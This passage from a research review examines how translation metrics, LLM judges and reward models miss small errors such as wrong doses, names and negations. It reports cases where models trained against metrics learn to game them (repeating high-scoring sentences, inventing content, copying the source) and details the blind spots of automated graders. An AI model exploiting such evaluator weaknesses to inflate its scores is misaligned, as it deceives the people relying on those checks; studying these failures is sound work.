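| One character substituted | 100 samples | 0.024 | 0.056 | 0.270 |
| One character substituted | two human references | 0.041 | 0.119 | 0.410 |
| Whole item replaced | 100 samples | 0.064 | 0.122 | 0.320 |
| Whole item replaced | two human references | 0.111 | 0.212 | 0.496 |

A wrong letter in a noun lowered the COMET score eleven times as much as a wrong digit in a number. This comparison is slightly biased against COMET, because a wrong letter usually produces an obvious misspelling, while a wrong digit produces another valid number. Replacing the whole noun or number is a better test, since the result is then a real word or number. Replacing the noun still lowered the score five times as much as replacing the number.

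The controls gave sensible results. Leaving the sentence in German lowered the score by 0.593, and substituting an unrelated sentence lowered it by 1.277. A second human translation scored almost the same as the first on average (0.022 higher), but the average absolute difference on individual sentences was 0.111. A harmless change of wording could therefore easily affect the score more than a changed digit. COMET could still do well in the 2021 test of altered numbers, because even a slight fall in the score was enough to pass.

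The samples are full of other errors, which might drown out a wrong digit, so Amrhein and Sennrich repeated the test with two human translations as references, this time altering the beam-search output. Every alteration now lowered the score more, so COMET is more sensitive when people use it as intended. But the falls grew for nouns as well, and a wrong letter still lowered the score ten times as much as a wrong digit, so poor references can't account for the gap. Retraining COMET on inserted errors didn't fully remove it either.

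The study covers one family of metrics and one language pair, and its translation models were trained on only 5.6 million sentence pairs. It is also weak evidence of how often readers would meet these errors, because random sampling produces unlikely words that beam search avoids. Numbers in the beam-search output matched the source about 96% of the time, more often than under any MBR selection, and an insensitive metric does less harm when few numbers are wrong.

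Ordinary systems still get numbers wrong, though. In *Investigating Numerical Translation with Large Language Models*, Tang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested how well open models translate numbers between Chinese and English, using examples from real business data. Even Llama 3.1 8B had error rates of up to 20% on some types of number, particularly those with large units such as "million" and "billion". The subject has had little attention since, according to *Analysis of Numerical Localisation in LLM Translations* (2026).

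### Searching beyond the samples

MBR can only reveal errors that the translation model makes. Jon and Bojar (*Breeding Machine Translations*, 2023) removed this limit with a genetic algorithm. It starts from 40 Czech-to-English translations of a sentence, copied to make a population of 2,000. In each round it favours the translations that score best on a chosen metric, splices some of them together, and randomly replaces, adds or deletes words. After 300 rounds, the top-scoring translation may be a sentence that no translation model would write.

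They counted a result as a flaw in the metric if the metric's score rose while the score from a separate metric, UniTE, fell. This happened for 57 of 150 sentences with reference-based COMET and for 142 with the reference-free version. One correct translation, "Model was killed by chef", became "Model Kiranti Tarkio killed by molluscan stalkier". The reference-free version rewarded invented names and rare words in general, and the reference-based version sometimes accepted changed or added names.

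Reference-free metrics had done surprisingly well on ACES, where they only had to compare fixed pairs of plausible translations. A search for high-scoring outputs can also find translations that no test designer would think of. No person rated these outputs, and UniTE may miss some of the same errors as COMET, in which case the counts are too low.

### Newer metrics and better translation models

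MBR is still widely used. In *When is more search useful?*, Garcia Gilabert, Sennrich and Martins (2026) applied it with COMET-22 to as many as 1,024 candidates per sentence. About 60% of sentences reached nearly all their gain by 128 candidates, and the rest kept improving. But they also measured the improvement with COMET-22, this time using human references, and they warn that such gains may not carry over to other metrics. COMET-22 is also one of the metrics that often missed wrong numbers and names on ACES.

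Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) provide the best evidence on whether the translations really improve, in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*. They sampled 128 translations per segment from Gemini 1.0 Pro, used each of several metrics to select one, and had people mark the errors using MQM. Selecting with a single metric generally did not beat the baseline of greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next word. Fluency tended to improve in well-served languages, but accuracy got worse for most language pairs.

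In one Chinese sentence, a seller says an order has not gone out yet and can ship that afternoon. Greedy decoding gave "The seller said not yet", which is stiff but accurate. MetricX and XCOMET-XXL selected a version in which the sellers "don't have it in stock yet". The human rater deducted 10 points from this version for inaccuracy. CometKiwi23-XXL and COMET-22 scored it below the greedy version.

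Combining the metrics helped because they disagreed about such translations. Kovacs and colleagues had each metric rank the 128 samples and kept the sample with the best average rank. With a varied group of metrics, including MetricX, COMET-22, BLEURT and several string-matching metrics, this method beat greedy decoding significantly over six language pairs. Using one MetricX model to make a shortlist and another to choose from it was less reliable. The table gives average penalties for accuracy errors in some of the domains, where lower is better.

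| Selection method | English–German news | Chinese–English news | Chinese–English manuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.65 | 3.03 | 1.38 |
| MetricX alone | 1.63 | 3.21 | 2.19 |
| Two MetricX models | 1.12 | 3.39 | 1.85 |
| Average rank over varied metrics | 0.59 | 3.21 | 0.96 |

The pattern has exceptions. In English–German user reviews, optimising for MetricX alone cut the accuracy penalty from 2.32 to 0.89, and in Chinese–English news even the varied group did slightly worse than greedy decoding. The ratings are also noisy, with one rater per translation. In the shipping example, "it is not yet ready" received a 5-point penalty, while "it was not ready yet" received none.

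These figures combine all accuracy errors, so they don't establish that wrong numbers, names or negations became more common. They do fit what Amrhein and Sennrich found, since optimising for a metric that gives more weight to smooth wording than to small changes of meaning should improve fluency and reduce accuracy. Kovacs and colleagues suggest another cause. As they used it, MetricX compares a candidate only with the other samples, not with the source, so a fluent mistake that many samples share will count as agreement.

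Checking the result with a different metric is a weak safeguard. In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) used COMET-22 to select among translations from Tower-v2, a strong translation model. From English into Chinese, the COMET score rose from 87.2 to 88.4 while chrF fell from 43.2 to 39.8. About a third of the sentences accounted for the disagreement. Scores on COMETKiwi and MetricX, which have similar designs and training data, also improved. Pombal and colleagues found the same kind of inflation when they compared COMET with human scores. Language-model judges were no better. Selecting with Prometheus 2 raised its own score from 3.54 to 4.06 out of 5 but worsened the score on every specialised translation metric.

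A fall in a string-matching score is weak evidence of harm by itself, since good paraphrases also cause one. *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues, 2026) describes overfitting to the chosen metric as a universal problem and proposes smoothing the table of pairwise scores before choosing an output. But in the paper's main test of COMET, with a small translation model, BLEU fell by only 0.5 points and the four other metrics all rose. This shows that COMET gained more than the others, which is a much milder problem than worse translations.

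### Training on the metric's choices

Selection affects one translation at a time, but training on the selected translations can teach the model to produce translations that the metric scores highly. In *Chasing COMET*, Guttmann, Pokrywka and colleagues (2024) trained an English–German biomedical system on 2 million sentences of its own output, selected with COMET. Other metrics can help detect over-fitting to COMET, but any wrong dose that COMET missed in the selected translations would have become training data.

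In published cases, the errors that become dominant during training are much cruder than a changed digit. *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (2023) describes a model trained to maximise BLEURT that came to produce the same few high-scoring sentences whatever the source said. In *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) repeatedly sampled eight translations and trained on the one that a reference-free COMET model scored highest. For a heading about drinking whisky, that COMET model gave 2.84 points to a correct English translation, 4.58 to a German version, although the target language was English, and 5.60 to an English version with five invented pieces of advice. In one set-up, the average BLEURT score dropped from 59.4 to 41.4 while the reference-based COMET score rose. Rules that rejected outputs of the wrong length or language prevented the collapse,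 but He and colleagues say that invented content is still hard to catch.

Newer metrics have similar gaps. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Mending the Holes*, found that training against MetricX-24 could lead a model to copy the source instead of translating it. They added a language check and a reward, worth up to 20 points, for matching each source word to a word in the translation. The reward works better against large omissions and additions than small ones. If a translation of an 18-word instruction loses only its "not", and every other word is still matched, the reward falls by about 0.6 points. A wrong dose would probably lower the reward even less, because the matching requires only loose similarity, and 25 and 250 are both numbers in the same place.

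## General text metrics and language-model judges tested with inserted errors

Inserted errors can test evaluators of any kind of text, not only translations. He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, inserted 18 kinds of error into human-written summaries, translations and Wikipedia paragraphs. They then scored the damaged texts with metrics built on pretrained language models, including BERTScore, COMET and BLEURT.

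They wanted to see whether each error lowered the score in proportion to the damage, but their test was less strict. A metric passed if its average score over the whole collection fell, even slightly, as the damage increased. For negation, they added "not" to a random share of the sentences. For names, they either swapped two within a text or replaced one with a phrase such as "a place". In one swap, a woman who went to Boston and talked about Paris now went to Paris and talked about Boston.

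He and colleagues list no metric as failing any of these tests. This is weak evidence that the metrics handle such errors well, because BLEU also passed every translation test. On ACES, BLEU got only 12% of the pairs with antonyms and other factual errors right. The results differ because He and colleagues left the rest of each text unchanged, as in the easy level of the ACES number test, so a slight loss of overlap was enough to pass.

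The failures they found were mostly cruder. BERTScore did not reliably fall when they cut off the end of a summary, and the reference-free version of COMET scored an untranslated copy of the source higher than a human translation (0.126 against 0.114). But one test, in which a language model replaced random words with its predictions, did produce small but severe errors. In one translation, the Greens and the SPD, two German parties, blamed "the State government". In the altered version, "Greens and others" blamed "the federal government", and the reference-free COMET score rose by 18.6%.

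None of the 18 tests covered wrong numbers. He and colleagues found these errors with an automatic search for word changes that BERTScore does not penalize. Changing "seven" coworkers to "eight" raised the score by 0.28%, and changed numbers, dates and times were among the most common results of the search. When general rules based on such examples were applied to the whole collection, BERTScore did penalize the changes overall, so the weakness depends on the sentence.

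The suggested workarounds are to give more weight to recall (here, how much of the reference the text covers), check the text's length and language, reject copies of the source, and combine several metrics. These suit the cruder failures. Only combining metrics could help with a missing "not", and only if one of the metrics detects it.

### One judge, three ways of grading

Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, ran a similar test on prompted judges. They had GPT-4-Turbo respond to 500 questions and tasks, then told it to damage its answers in specified ways. Graduate students checked the damaged answers by hand. Of the 2,400 altered answers, 1,884 contain errors of 22 kinds and 516 contain harmless changes such as paraphrases. The errors include misspellings, ignored instructions, wrong units, "1887" for "1987" and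 "won't have" for "will have".

The judges were GPT-4-Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 70B and Prometheus 2, a model trained specifically for grading. None of them had a source document to check the answers against. The researchers used three methods:

- **Single score.** The judge sees the question and one answer. It catches an error if it scores the altered answer below the original.
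- **Pairwise comparison.** The judge sees both answers, twice, with the order reversed the second time. It catches an error if it picks the original both times.
- **Reference-guided score.** The judge sees the original answer as a reference. It catches an error if it gives the altered answer less than 10 out of 10.

The table gives the share of errors that GPT-4-Turbo caught with one of the better prompts for each method.

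| Change to the answer | Single score | Pairwise | With reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact negated | 54% | 73% | 100% |
| Wrong name | 49% | 72% | 91% |
| Wrong number | 41% | 60% | 92% |
| Wrong unit | 79% | 52% | 87% |
| Important fact deleted | 36% | 13% | 48% |
| Spelling error | 20% | 7% | 86% |
| Harmless change that affected the result | 29% | 28% | 37% |

GPT-4-Turbo was the best of the judges that worked without a reference. When scoring one answer at a time, Gemini 1.5 Pro missed 85% of the wrong numbers and Claude 3 Opus missed 89%.

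Without a reference, a judge can catch an error only by recalling the correct fact or detecting a contradiction within the answer. This may be why negated facts were easier to catch than wrong numbers. "Won't have" often contradicts common knowledge or the next sentence, while 1887 looks as plausible as 1987. The judge also missed four out of five spelling errors, so too much attention to the surface of the text does not explain its misses, though it seems to explain those of some neural metrics.

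The excellent results with a reference overstate the judge's ability. The reference was the original text into which the researchers had inserted the error, so the judge had to do little more than spot the one difference. The criterion was also generous. Of the 74 answers with a wrong number, only six received 10 out of 10, but another 21 received 9 and 15 received 8. A filter that accepted every answer with a score of 8 or more would have let through 57% of the wrong numbers and 16% of the negated facts.

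A strict judge can look accurate if it is tested only on answers with errors. When given a reference answer, Llama 3 70B gave full marks to only 1% of the answers with factual errors, compared with 11% for GPT-4-Turbo, but it also gave full marks to only 13% of the answers with harmless changes. A test therefore needs both errors and harmless changes. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), a toolkit for checking judges, combines edits that should reverse a verdict with paraphrases and formatting changes that should not affect it.

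Judges also noticed some errors without lowering the score. In one set-up, Doddapaneni and colleagues told GPT-4-Turbo to grade factual answers for invented content and explain its score. It lowered the score for 127 of the 483 factual errors. Another model read the explanations and found that GPT-4-Turbo had pointed out a mistake in a further 111. Counting these raises the share caught from 26% to 49%, so almost half of the errors the judge noticed did not lower its score.

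*RankJudge* (2026) tests judges on pairs of synthetic conversations, one of which has a planted flaw. In one pair, the flaw is a reply that evades a question about finance. GPT-5.5 correctly identified the type of flaw and the turn where it occurred, but still gave the wrong verdict. This single example doesn't show how common such failures are.

### Errors that nobody planted

Kamoi, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* that inserted errors cannot test error detection in realistic settings. They instead designed three tasks on which language models often make mistakes on their own. The tasks are writing a maths problem that meets several requirements, checking each part of a claim against a passage of evidence, and deciding whether a question has an answer or rests on a false detail. Fourteen experts spent about 90 hours marking 900 answers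 from GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B.

Twelve models then judged whether each answer contained an error. They received the whole task, including any evidence, but no reference answer. The table gives the recall of the two strongest models and of human experts.

| Task | Who wrote the answers | GPT-4 (January 2024) | Claude 3 Opus | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a maths problem | GPT-4 | 60% | 36% | 82% |
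| Write a maths problem | Llama 2 | 87% | 73% | 97% |
| Check a claim against evidence | GPT-4 | 12% | 39% | 96% |
| Check a claim against evidence | Llama 2 | 55% | 33% | 100% |
| Decide whether a question has an answer | GPT-4 | 13% | 26% | 86% |
| Decide whether a question has an answer | Llama 2 | 62% | 13% | 100% |

When GPT-4 did flag an answer as faulty, it was usually right, with a precision of at least 88% on every task. Some weaker models had much higher recall, but only because they flagged most answers. Llama 2 70B flagged 83% of the faulty GPT-4 answers in the evidence task, but its precision was no better than random guessing.

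These figures are much lower than the best results on inserted errors, but the two kinds of test differ in the type of error as well as its source. Few of the errors in Kamoi and colleagues' test resemble a dropped "not". Many are faulty reasoning or unmet requirements, and in the evidence task a judge must redo the whole check to find an error. The low recall is therefore good evidence that the judges of 2024 missed difficult errors, but much weaker evidence about how well they detected small changes of meaning.

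In the evidence task, GPT-4 found only 12% of the faulty GPT-4 answers but 55% of the faulty Llama 2 answers. Llama 2 may have made more mistakes per answer, and a judge that gives one verdict per answer needs to find only one. But Claude 3 Opus did slightly better on GPT-4's answers than on Llama 2's in two of the three tasks. This fits another explanation, that a judge tends to overlook mistakes that it or a closely related model would make.

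### How much depends on the question

Much of the disagreement between studies comes from giving the judge different inputs and tasks. The results for one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, illustrate this.

*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) had a compressed version of the model compare good answers with damaged ones in four languages. The judge saw the prompt and both answers, in both orders, and chose the better one. It had no source and no instruction to look for errors. There were five kinds of damage: changing numbers by a random amount, removing capitalised and other name-like words, cutting off the end, shuffling the sentences, and padding the answer with repetition.

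| Language | Right answer chosen | Same verdict in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| English | 81.5% | 63% |
| Hindi | 83.5% | 67% |
| Arabic | 77.0% | 64% |
| Swahili | 66.0% | 48% |

These totals cover all five kinds of damage, and KC gives separate figures only for the padded answers, so readers can't tell how well the judge handled numbers or names. Removing names may also have worked differently in Hindi and Arabic, whose scripts have no capital letters. With only ten original answers per language, the differences between English, Hindi and Arabic could easily be noise. The Swahili result is harder to dismiss as noise because reversing the order changed the verdict on more than half of the items.

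The same model did much worse when it judged each answer alone. For *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), another small model wrote two answers to each of 493 prompts, one to satisfy a written criterion and one to violate it. Qwen2.5-7B gave the right verdict on both answers in only 37.7% of pairs, compared with the 25% expected from random yes-or-no verdicts. It gave both answers the same verdict in 44.4% of pairs and got both wrong in 17.8%.

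The two studies used different materials, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the method. However, GPT-4-Turbo also caught more wrong numbers, wrong names and negated facts when it compared two answers than when it scored each one alone. A comparison draws attention to the place where the texts differ. Someone deciding whether to release a single translation or summary has no error-free version to compare it with, so pairwise tests are likely to overstate how many errors an evaluator would catch in that situation.

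When models are asked to locate an error, their success depends heavily on the kind of error. *ReFACT* (2025) has models point to the altered words in scientific texts. GPT-4o correctly located 66% of negations but only 47% of swapped names and terms. For Llama-3.3-70B, the figures were 69% and 13%. Grammar and context alone may be enough to detect a misplaced "not", but detecting a swapped technical term requires knowledge of the science.

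The wording of the request can also affect how many errors a model finds. Kamoi and colleagues found that asking a model to "detect errors" raised recall by an average of 17% compared with asking whether the answer was valid, although it hardly changed for the strongest models. Access to the source document probably matters more. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), every judge did better with it than without it.

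### Judges that overrule the reference

A trusted text helps only if the judge follows it. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave 13 judges a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and asked whether the candidate was correct according to the reference. They then repeated the test with a wrong answer as the reference.

One of their questions is about the best goalkeeper, and the original reference is Gianluigi Buffon. A "random swap" replaced Buffon with Joyce John II, who has nothing to do with football, and a "plausible swap" replaced him with another goalkeeper, Jens Lehmann. The instructions stayed the same, so after the plausible swap a judge should accept Lehmann as the answer and reject Buffon. The table shows accuracy before and after the swap.

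| Judge | Science questions, random swap | Science questions, plausible swap | General questions (PopQA), random swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% → 36.2% | 92.0% → 78.8% | 99.2% → 85.7% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% → 49.8% | 99.1% → 77.1% | 98.0% → 70.9% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% → 49.3% | 91.7% → 72.6% | 99.5% → 86.5% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% → 85.2% | 99.2% → 95.7% | 99.7% → 97.8% |
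| GPT-5 | 97.6% → 95.3% | 99.4% → 98.1% | 99.7% → 99.3% |

Half of the candidate answers matched the reference, so a judge that rejected everything would have 50% accuracy. GPT-4o's accuracy was very close to that on the science questions after a random swap. Lee and colleagues report that accuracy fell most when the candidate and the reference gave the same wrong answer but the judge rejected the candidate. This counts in the test as a false alarm rather than a missed error.

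False alarms alone cannot explain Llama-3.3-70B's 36.2%. Even if the judge rejected every candidate that matched the reference, it must also have accepted at least 28% of those that contradicted the reference. These missed errors are basic, since the judge was given the reference and only had to compare two short answers.

Lee and colleagues attribute the losses to knowledge that the models acquired in training, and they have good evidence. Swapping the reference made almost no difference when the new one matched the judge's own answer to the question. The losses were larger when the new reference was a famous person than when it was an obscure one. They were smaller for questions whose answers change quickly, where a model has less reason to rely on what it learned.

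The same tendency could hide a dangerous error. If a doctor prescribes an unusually low dose and a translation replaces it with the usual one, a judge that relies on its medical knowledge might score that translation higher than one with the correct dose. Lee and colleagues did not test this, and they warn that their results come only from question answering and may not extend to tasks such as summarisation.

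A judge may not always be right to follow a reference. Kim and colleagues found that human reference translations often contain errors, and a judge that never questioned them would repeat those errors. In Lee and colleagues' test, however, the instructions made the reference the standard of correctness. A prescription is likewise the standard for its translation, because the translator's job is to convey the dose, not to correct it.

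Lee and colleagues conclude that the weakness persists in larger models, which is true of the ordinary models they tested but not of GPT-5. Qwen-2.5-32B, for example, lost more accuracy than the 7B version, while GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four question sets. The two judges in the table that lost little accuracy, GPT-5 and the reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B, both work through a problem before they answer.

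Changing the judge works much better for this problem than changing the prompt. Asking GPT-4o, an ordinary model, to reason step by step reduced the loss after a random swap from 27.1 points to 15.7 on general questions, but increased it from 48.7 points to 66.2 on science questions. Lee and colleagues found that written reasoning gave GPT-4o more opportunity to use its own knowledge instead of the reference when the reference was absurd. A firmer instruction to follow the reference helped on every collection, but still left a loss of 34.1 points on the science questions.

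### Are inserted errors too easy?

The evidence that strong current judges catch most inserted errors comes from tests that gave a capable model a trusted text to check against and a narrow question. GPT-5's results come from such tests, though it is no longer a new model. So do those in *When Citations Mislead?* (2026), in which seven recent models checked legal claims against the decisions those claims cited. GLM-4.7 was the best at rejecting contradictions, wrongly accepting only 1.18% of the claims that the decision contradicted. However, it accepted 9.55% of the claims that the decision neither supported nor contradicted. The other models also accepted claims of this second kind more often than contradicted ones.

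These results are much better than GPT-4-Turbo's in 2024, when it missed 59% of wrong numbers in answers it scored one at a time, but the tasks also differed. GPT-4-Turbo had to give a general score without a reference, while GLM-4.7 had the decision and only had to determine whether that decision supported the claim. With a reference, GPT-4-Turbo gave full marks to only 8% of the answers with a wrong number. The 1.18% covers contradictions in general, and Lee and colleagues swapped whole answers, so neither result gives a rate for dropped negations or altered doses.

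Inserted errors may be easier to find than real ones. The most direct evidence comes from *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), in which the same judge, checking clinical notes, scored 0.939 on errors the researchers had constructed and 0.827 on a set curated by doctors. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026) found that judges caught most inserted false findings but often miscounted the errors that experts had marked.

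There is good reason to expect such a gap, because inserted errors are usually of a kind that researchers could describe in a sentence, and a language model often writes them on request. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) found that machine-generated errors in mathematics fall into tight, recurring groups, while human errors are more scattered, and suggests that this is why judges accustomed to machine-made errors struggle with human work. The finding is only partly relevant to evaluators of machine-written text, where the real errors also come from machines, but it shows how narrow a collection of generated errors can be.

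However, current judges can sometimes find real errors. With the source and a good prompt, GPT-5.4 found more of the severe errors in Popov and colleagues' real translations than a professional linguist did. Although the study used a loose criterion for a match, its result reflects live use better than any test with inserted errors. Kamoi and colleagues' recall of 12% is a poor guide to current judges because it comes from much older models and from errors that were difficult for other reasons.

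A high score on inserted errors is probably the most a judge will achieve on real errors of the same kind, with the same prompt and the same access to a source. A low score is more informative, because a judge that misses an altered number in an otherwise perfect answer is unlikely to find one among several awkward sentences, unless it rejects the text for some other reason.

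## Reward models and subtly wrong answers

A developer can tell a judge model to look for wrong numbers, but an ordinary reward model takes no such instructions, so how heavily it penalises a wrong dose depends on its training.

### Learning from pairs

The usual way to train a reward model on preference pairs relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for predicting the outcome of paired comparisons. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, give it in this form, where r is the reward model's score:

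P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Only the gap between the two scores matters. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 point gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the model to make this loss as small as possible, on average, over all the pairs:

loss = log(1 + exp(r(rejected) − r(chosen)))

The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.05 when the chosen answer leads by 3 points, and 3.05 when it trails by 3.

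Since the labels don't record why an answer was preferred, a reward model can do well by learning any trait that preferred answers usually share. *RRM* (2024) points out that if 80% of the preferred answers are longer than the rejected ones, counting tokens (words and parts of words) gives 80% accuracy. The labels are also noisy. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) puts agreement between annotators at only about 63% in one widely used collection of preferences.

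In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) give a real example of the result. They asked what happened to Schrödinger's cat, a physics thought experiment, and scored three answers with the reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B. The last column shows the Bradley-Terry formula applied to the answers' scores.

| Answer | Score | Predicted chance that a rater prefers the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct: the cat illustrates quantum superposition | 4.48 | |
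| Wrong: the same sentence, with "entanglement" for "superposition" | 4.47 | 50.2% |
| Wrong: the second answer plus a remark on how paradoxical quantum mechanics is | 4.66 | 45.5% |

The wrong word lowered the score by 0.01 points, and the empty remark raised it by 0.19. The percentages are only illustrative, because Wang and colleagues describe this type of model as predicting a mean and a spread instead of a single score. But the longer wrong answer ranks first regardless of the formula.

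A reward model can also prefer an answer with a wrong number. Suppose it deducts 0.1 points for writing 250 mg of hydralazine instead of 25 mg, and adds 0.3 for a friendly opening and neat bullet points. The polished answer with the tenfold dose then scores 0.2 points higher than a plain, correct one.

### When style favours the wrong answer

RM-Bench measures how often this happens. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) notes that only the 129 chat prompts, out of 1,327 prompts in total, have wrong answers with inserted factual errors. For each of these, GPT-4o wrote a correct answer and then added the errors, and people checked both versions. One example that Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o to imitate gives the human knee three cruciate ligaments instead of two.

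Each maths and code pair contains one right and one wrong answer, chosen from several that GPT-4o wrote in the ordinary way. In one pair, the task is to round halves away from zero, so 14.5 becomes 15. The wrong program uses Python's built-in rounding, which gives 14. The rest of the prompts concern safety, and their paired answers differ in whether they refuse a request, which is not a subtle difference.

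Every answer comes in three styles: short, long in plain text, and long with headings and bold type. Liu and colleagues compared every version of the right answer with every version of the wrong one. The table shows pairwise accuracy, where random guessing would score 50%.

| Reward model | Right answer more elaborate | Same style | Wrong answer more elaborate | Chat prompts, all styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
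| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 69.5% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% | 71.2% |
| BTRM_Qwen2_7b | 90.7% | 69.7% | 34.5% | 57.1% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | 78.6% |

The Skywork model had the highest overall average of nearly 40 models, yet it did slightly worse than chance when the wrong answer was more elaborate than the right one. In those cases, its accuracy was 28.4% on maths and 30.7% on code.

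SOLAR did best when the wrong answer was more elaborate, but worse than the others when the right answer was more elaborate. This pattern could come from a preference for plain answers rather than from detecting errors, so the same-style column is a better guide to error detection. Scores in that column range from about 68% to 75% for these four models, even with the easy safety prompts included.

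Even in that column, many pairs are not minimal pairs, because the longer versions of the right and wrong answers often differ in wording and detail as well as in the error. In the chat set, the long wrong answers average 406 tokens and the long right ones 351, so a preference for length would lower accuracy there too. Only the short versions, at about 40 tokens each, come close to being minimal pairs.

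These models are all more than two years old, but researchers still use the benchmark. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (November 2026) reports reward-model accuracy on it.

### Errors made on request and errors made naturally

The original RewardBench, the most widely used test of reward models, is close to saturation, according to *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026). Malik and colleagues built a harder successor, RewardBench 2, on which models score about 20 points lower on average. One of its six parts tests factual accuracy on 475 prompts from real conversations with chatbots. The reward model scores four answers to each prompt and passes if it gives the highest score to the only accurate one. Random guessing would pass 25% of the time.

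Nine language models wrote the answers, sometimes normally and sometimes with an extra instruction to make subtle factual errors. Malik and colleagues describe the final mixture as 213 natural and 269 instructed completions. But 475 prompts with four answers each make 1,900 completions, so these figures probably count prompts by how their wrong answers were produced.

One prompt asks how Test cricket differs from one-day cricket. In one wrong answer, a team has unlimited overs but only 90 minutes per innings, and in another, hitting a six earns a "bat-smacking bonus".

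GPT-4o classified the answers as accurate or inaccurate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate answer in each set of four, and the researchers dropped the roughly 30% of sets on which the two models disagreed. Dropping them makes the labels more reliable but the test easier, because they probably included many of the subtlest errors. An error that both models overlooked could still end up in the "accurate" answer.

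The table shows scores on this part of the benchmark. The last row comes from *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), which tested small judges that grade answers against a generated list of criteria.

| Evaluator | Kind | Accurate answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b | judge trained for grading | 87.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | reward model | 84.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | general model used as a judge | 82.7% |
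| Gemini 2.5 Pro | general model used as a judge | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | reward model, 2024 | 69.9% |
| Judges with 4 to 8 billion parameters | small models with criteria | 44% to 45% |

The newer Skywork model scored almost 15 points higher than the older one of the same size. Its 84.6% understates its performance relative to the RM-Bench figures, because it had to rank the correct answer above three wrong ones at once. In each failure, it ranked between one and three wrong answers above the correct one, so its pairwise accuracy must lie between about 85% and 95%. The general models in the table date from 2025, and their successors may well do better.

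The choice of training data made a large difference. Malik and colleagues started from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model and reached 75.4% with one set of preference pairs and 62.5% with another. The second set gave better results on safety and on keeping answers on topic, so a developer who looked only at those results would have chosen the model that missed more factual errors.

Malik and colleagues built one version of the test with only natural errors, one with only errors a language model was told to make, and one with both. For anyone who relies on inserted errors, their most important finding is that reward models did worst on the version with only natural errors. They conclude that reward models are good at noticing errors a language model makes on request, though they don't report the size of the difference.

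The likely reason is that models told to make mistakes produce unnatural ones. A model trying to explain cricket correctly would not invent a bonus for smacking the bat, but it could easily get the length of an innings wrong, and an unintended mistake like that fits with the rest of the answer. Which model writes the answers seems to matter less, since taking all four from one model instead of several made no clear difference to the difficulty.

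Bad labels could explain part of the gap. GPT-4o and Claude may have marked some correct natural answers as wrong, and a reward model would then lose points for scoring those answers highly. This is less likely for instructed answers, which were written to be wrong. However, the researchers removed the sets on which GPT-4o and Claude disagreed, which probably made the natural version easier.

The result also agrees with the evidence on judges, which did better on constructed errors in clinical notes than on errors that doctors had curated. On RM-Bench, the best model also did worse on natural errors in maths and code (60.6% and 54.5%) than on inserted errors in chat (69.5%), though the difference in subject may explain this. Accuracy on inserted errors therefore probably overstates how well reward models detect natural errors, as it does for judges.

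### Does the score depend on the question?

A subtly wrong answer can still be coherent. If a question mentions 25 mg and the answer copies it as 250 mg, every later calculation can follow correctly from the wrong number. An evaluator has to compare the answer with the question to catch the error.

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, tested whether reward models for mathematics make this comparison. These models learn from labels of right and wrong instead of preference pairs. The researchers kept each solution fixed, altered the question, and measured how much the score changed in either direction. Deleting the question changed scores the least, substituting a different question changed them more, and replacing the question's numbers with random ones changed them the most, especially on a set of school-level word problems.

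Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly check whether a solution is coherent, not whether it solves the problem. Their result for deleted questions supports this only weakly, because a solution usually repeats the figures it uses and so reveals much of the question. The result for changed numbers is more encouraging than their title suggests. Changing the numbers in the question makes a correct solution wrong, so its score should change, and a model that ignored the question would have given it the same score.

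They also used the reward models to choose the best of several solutions. With a small Llama model writing eight solutions per problem, the choice had these effects on average accuracy:

| What the reward model saw | Accuracy of the chosen solutions |
|---|---|
| No selection | 24.8% |
| Solution and correct question | 35.2% |
| Solution only | 32.2% |
| Solution and a different question | 24.0% |

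Selecting solutions with the reward model kept most of its accuracy gain when the question was removed, but produced no gain when the question was mismatched. When a stronger model wrote 16 solutions, removing the question lowered accuracy only from 66.5% to 66.1%, but selection had raised it by only about two points.

The study gives good evidence that these models use the numbers in a question. It gives no evidence on whether they would catch a single wrong number, because random numbers throughout a question are a much larger mismatch than one miscopied figure.

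### Scoring each step or sentence

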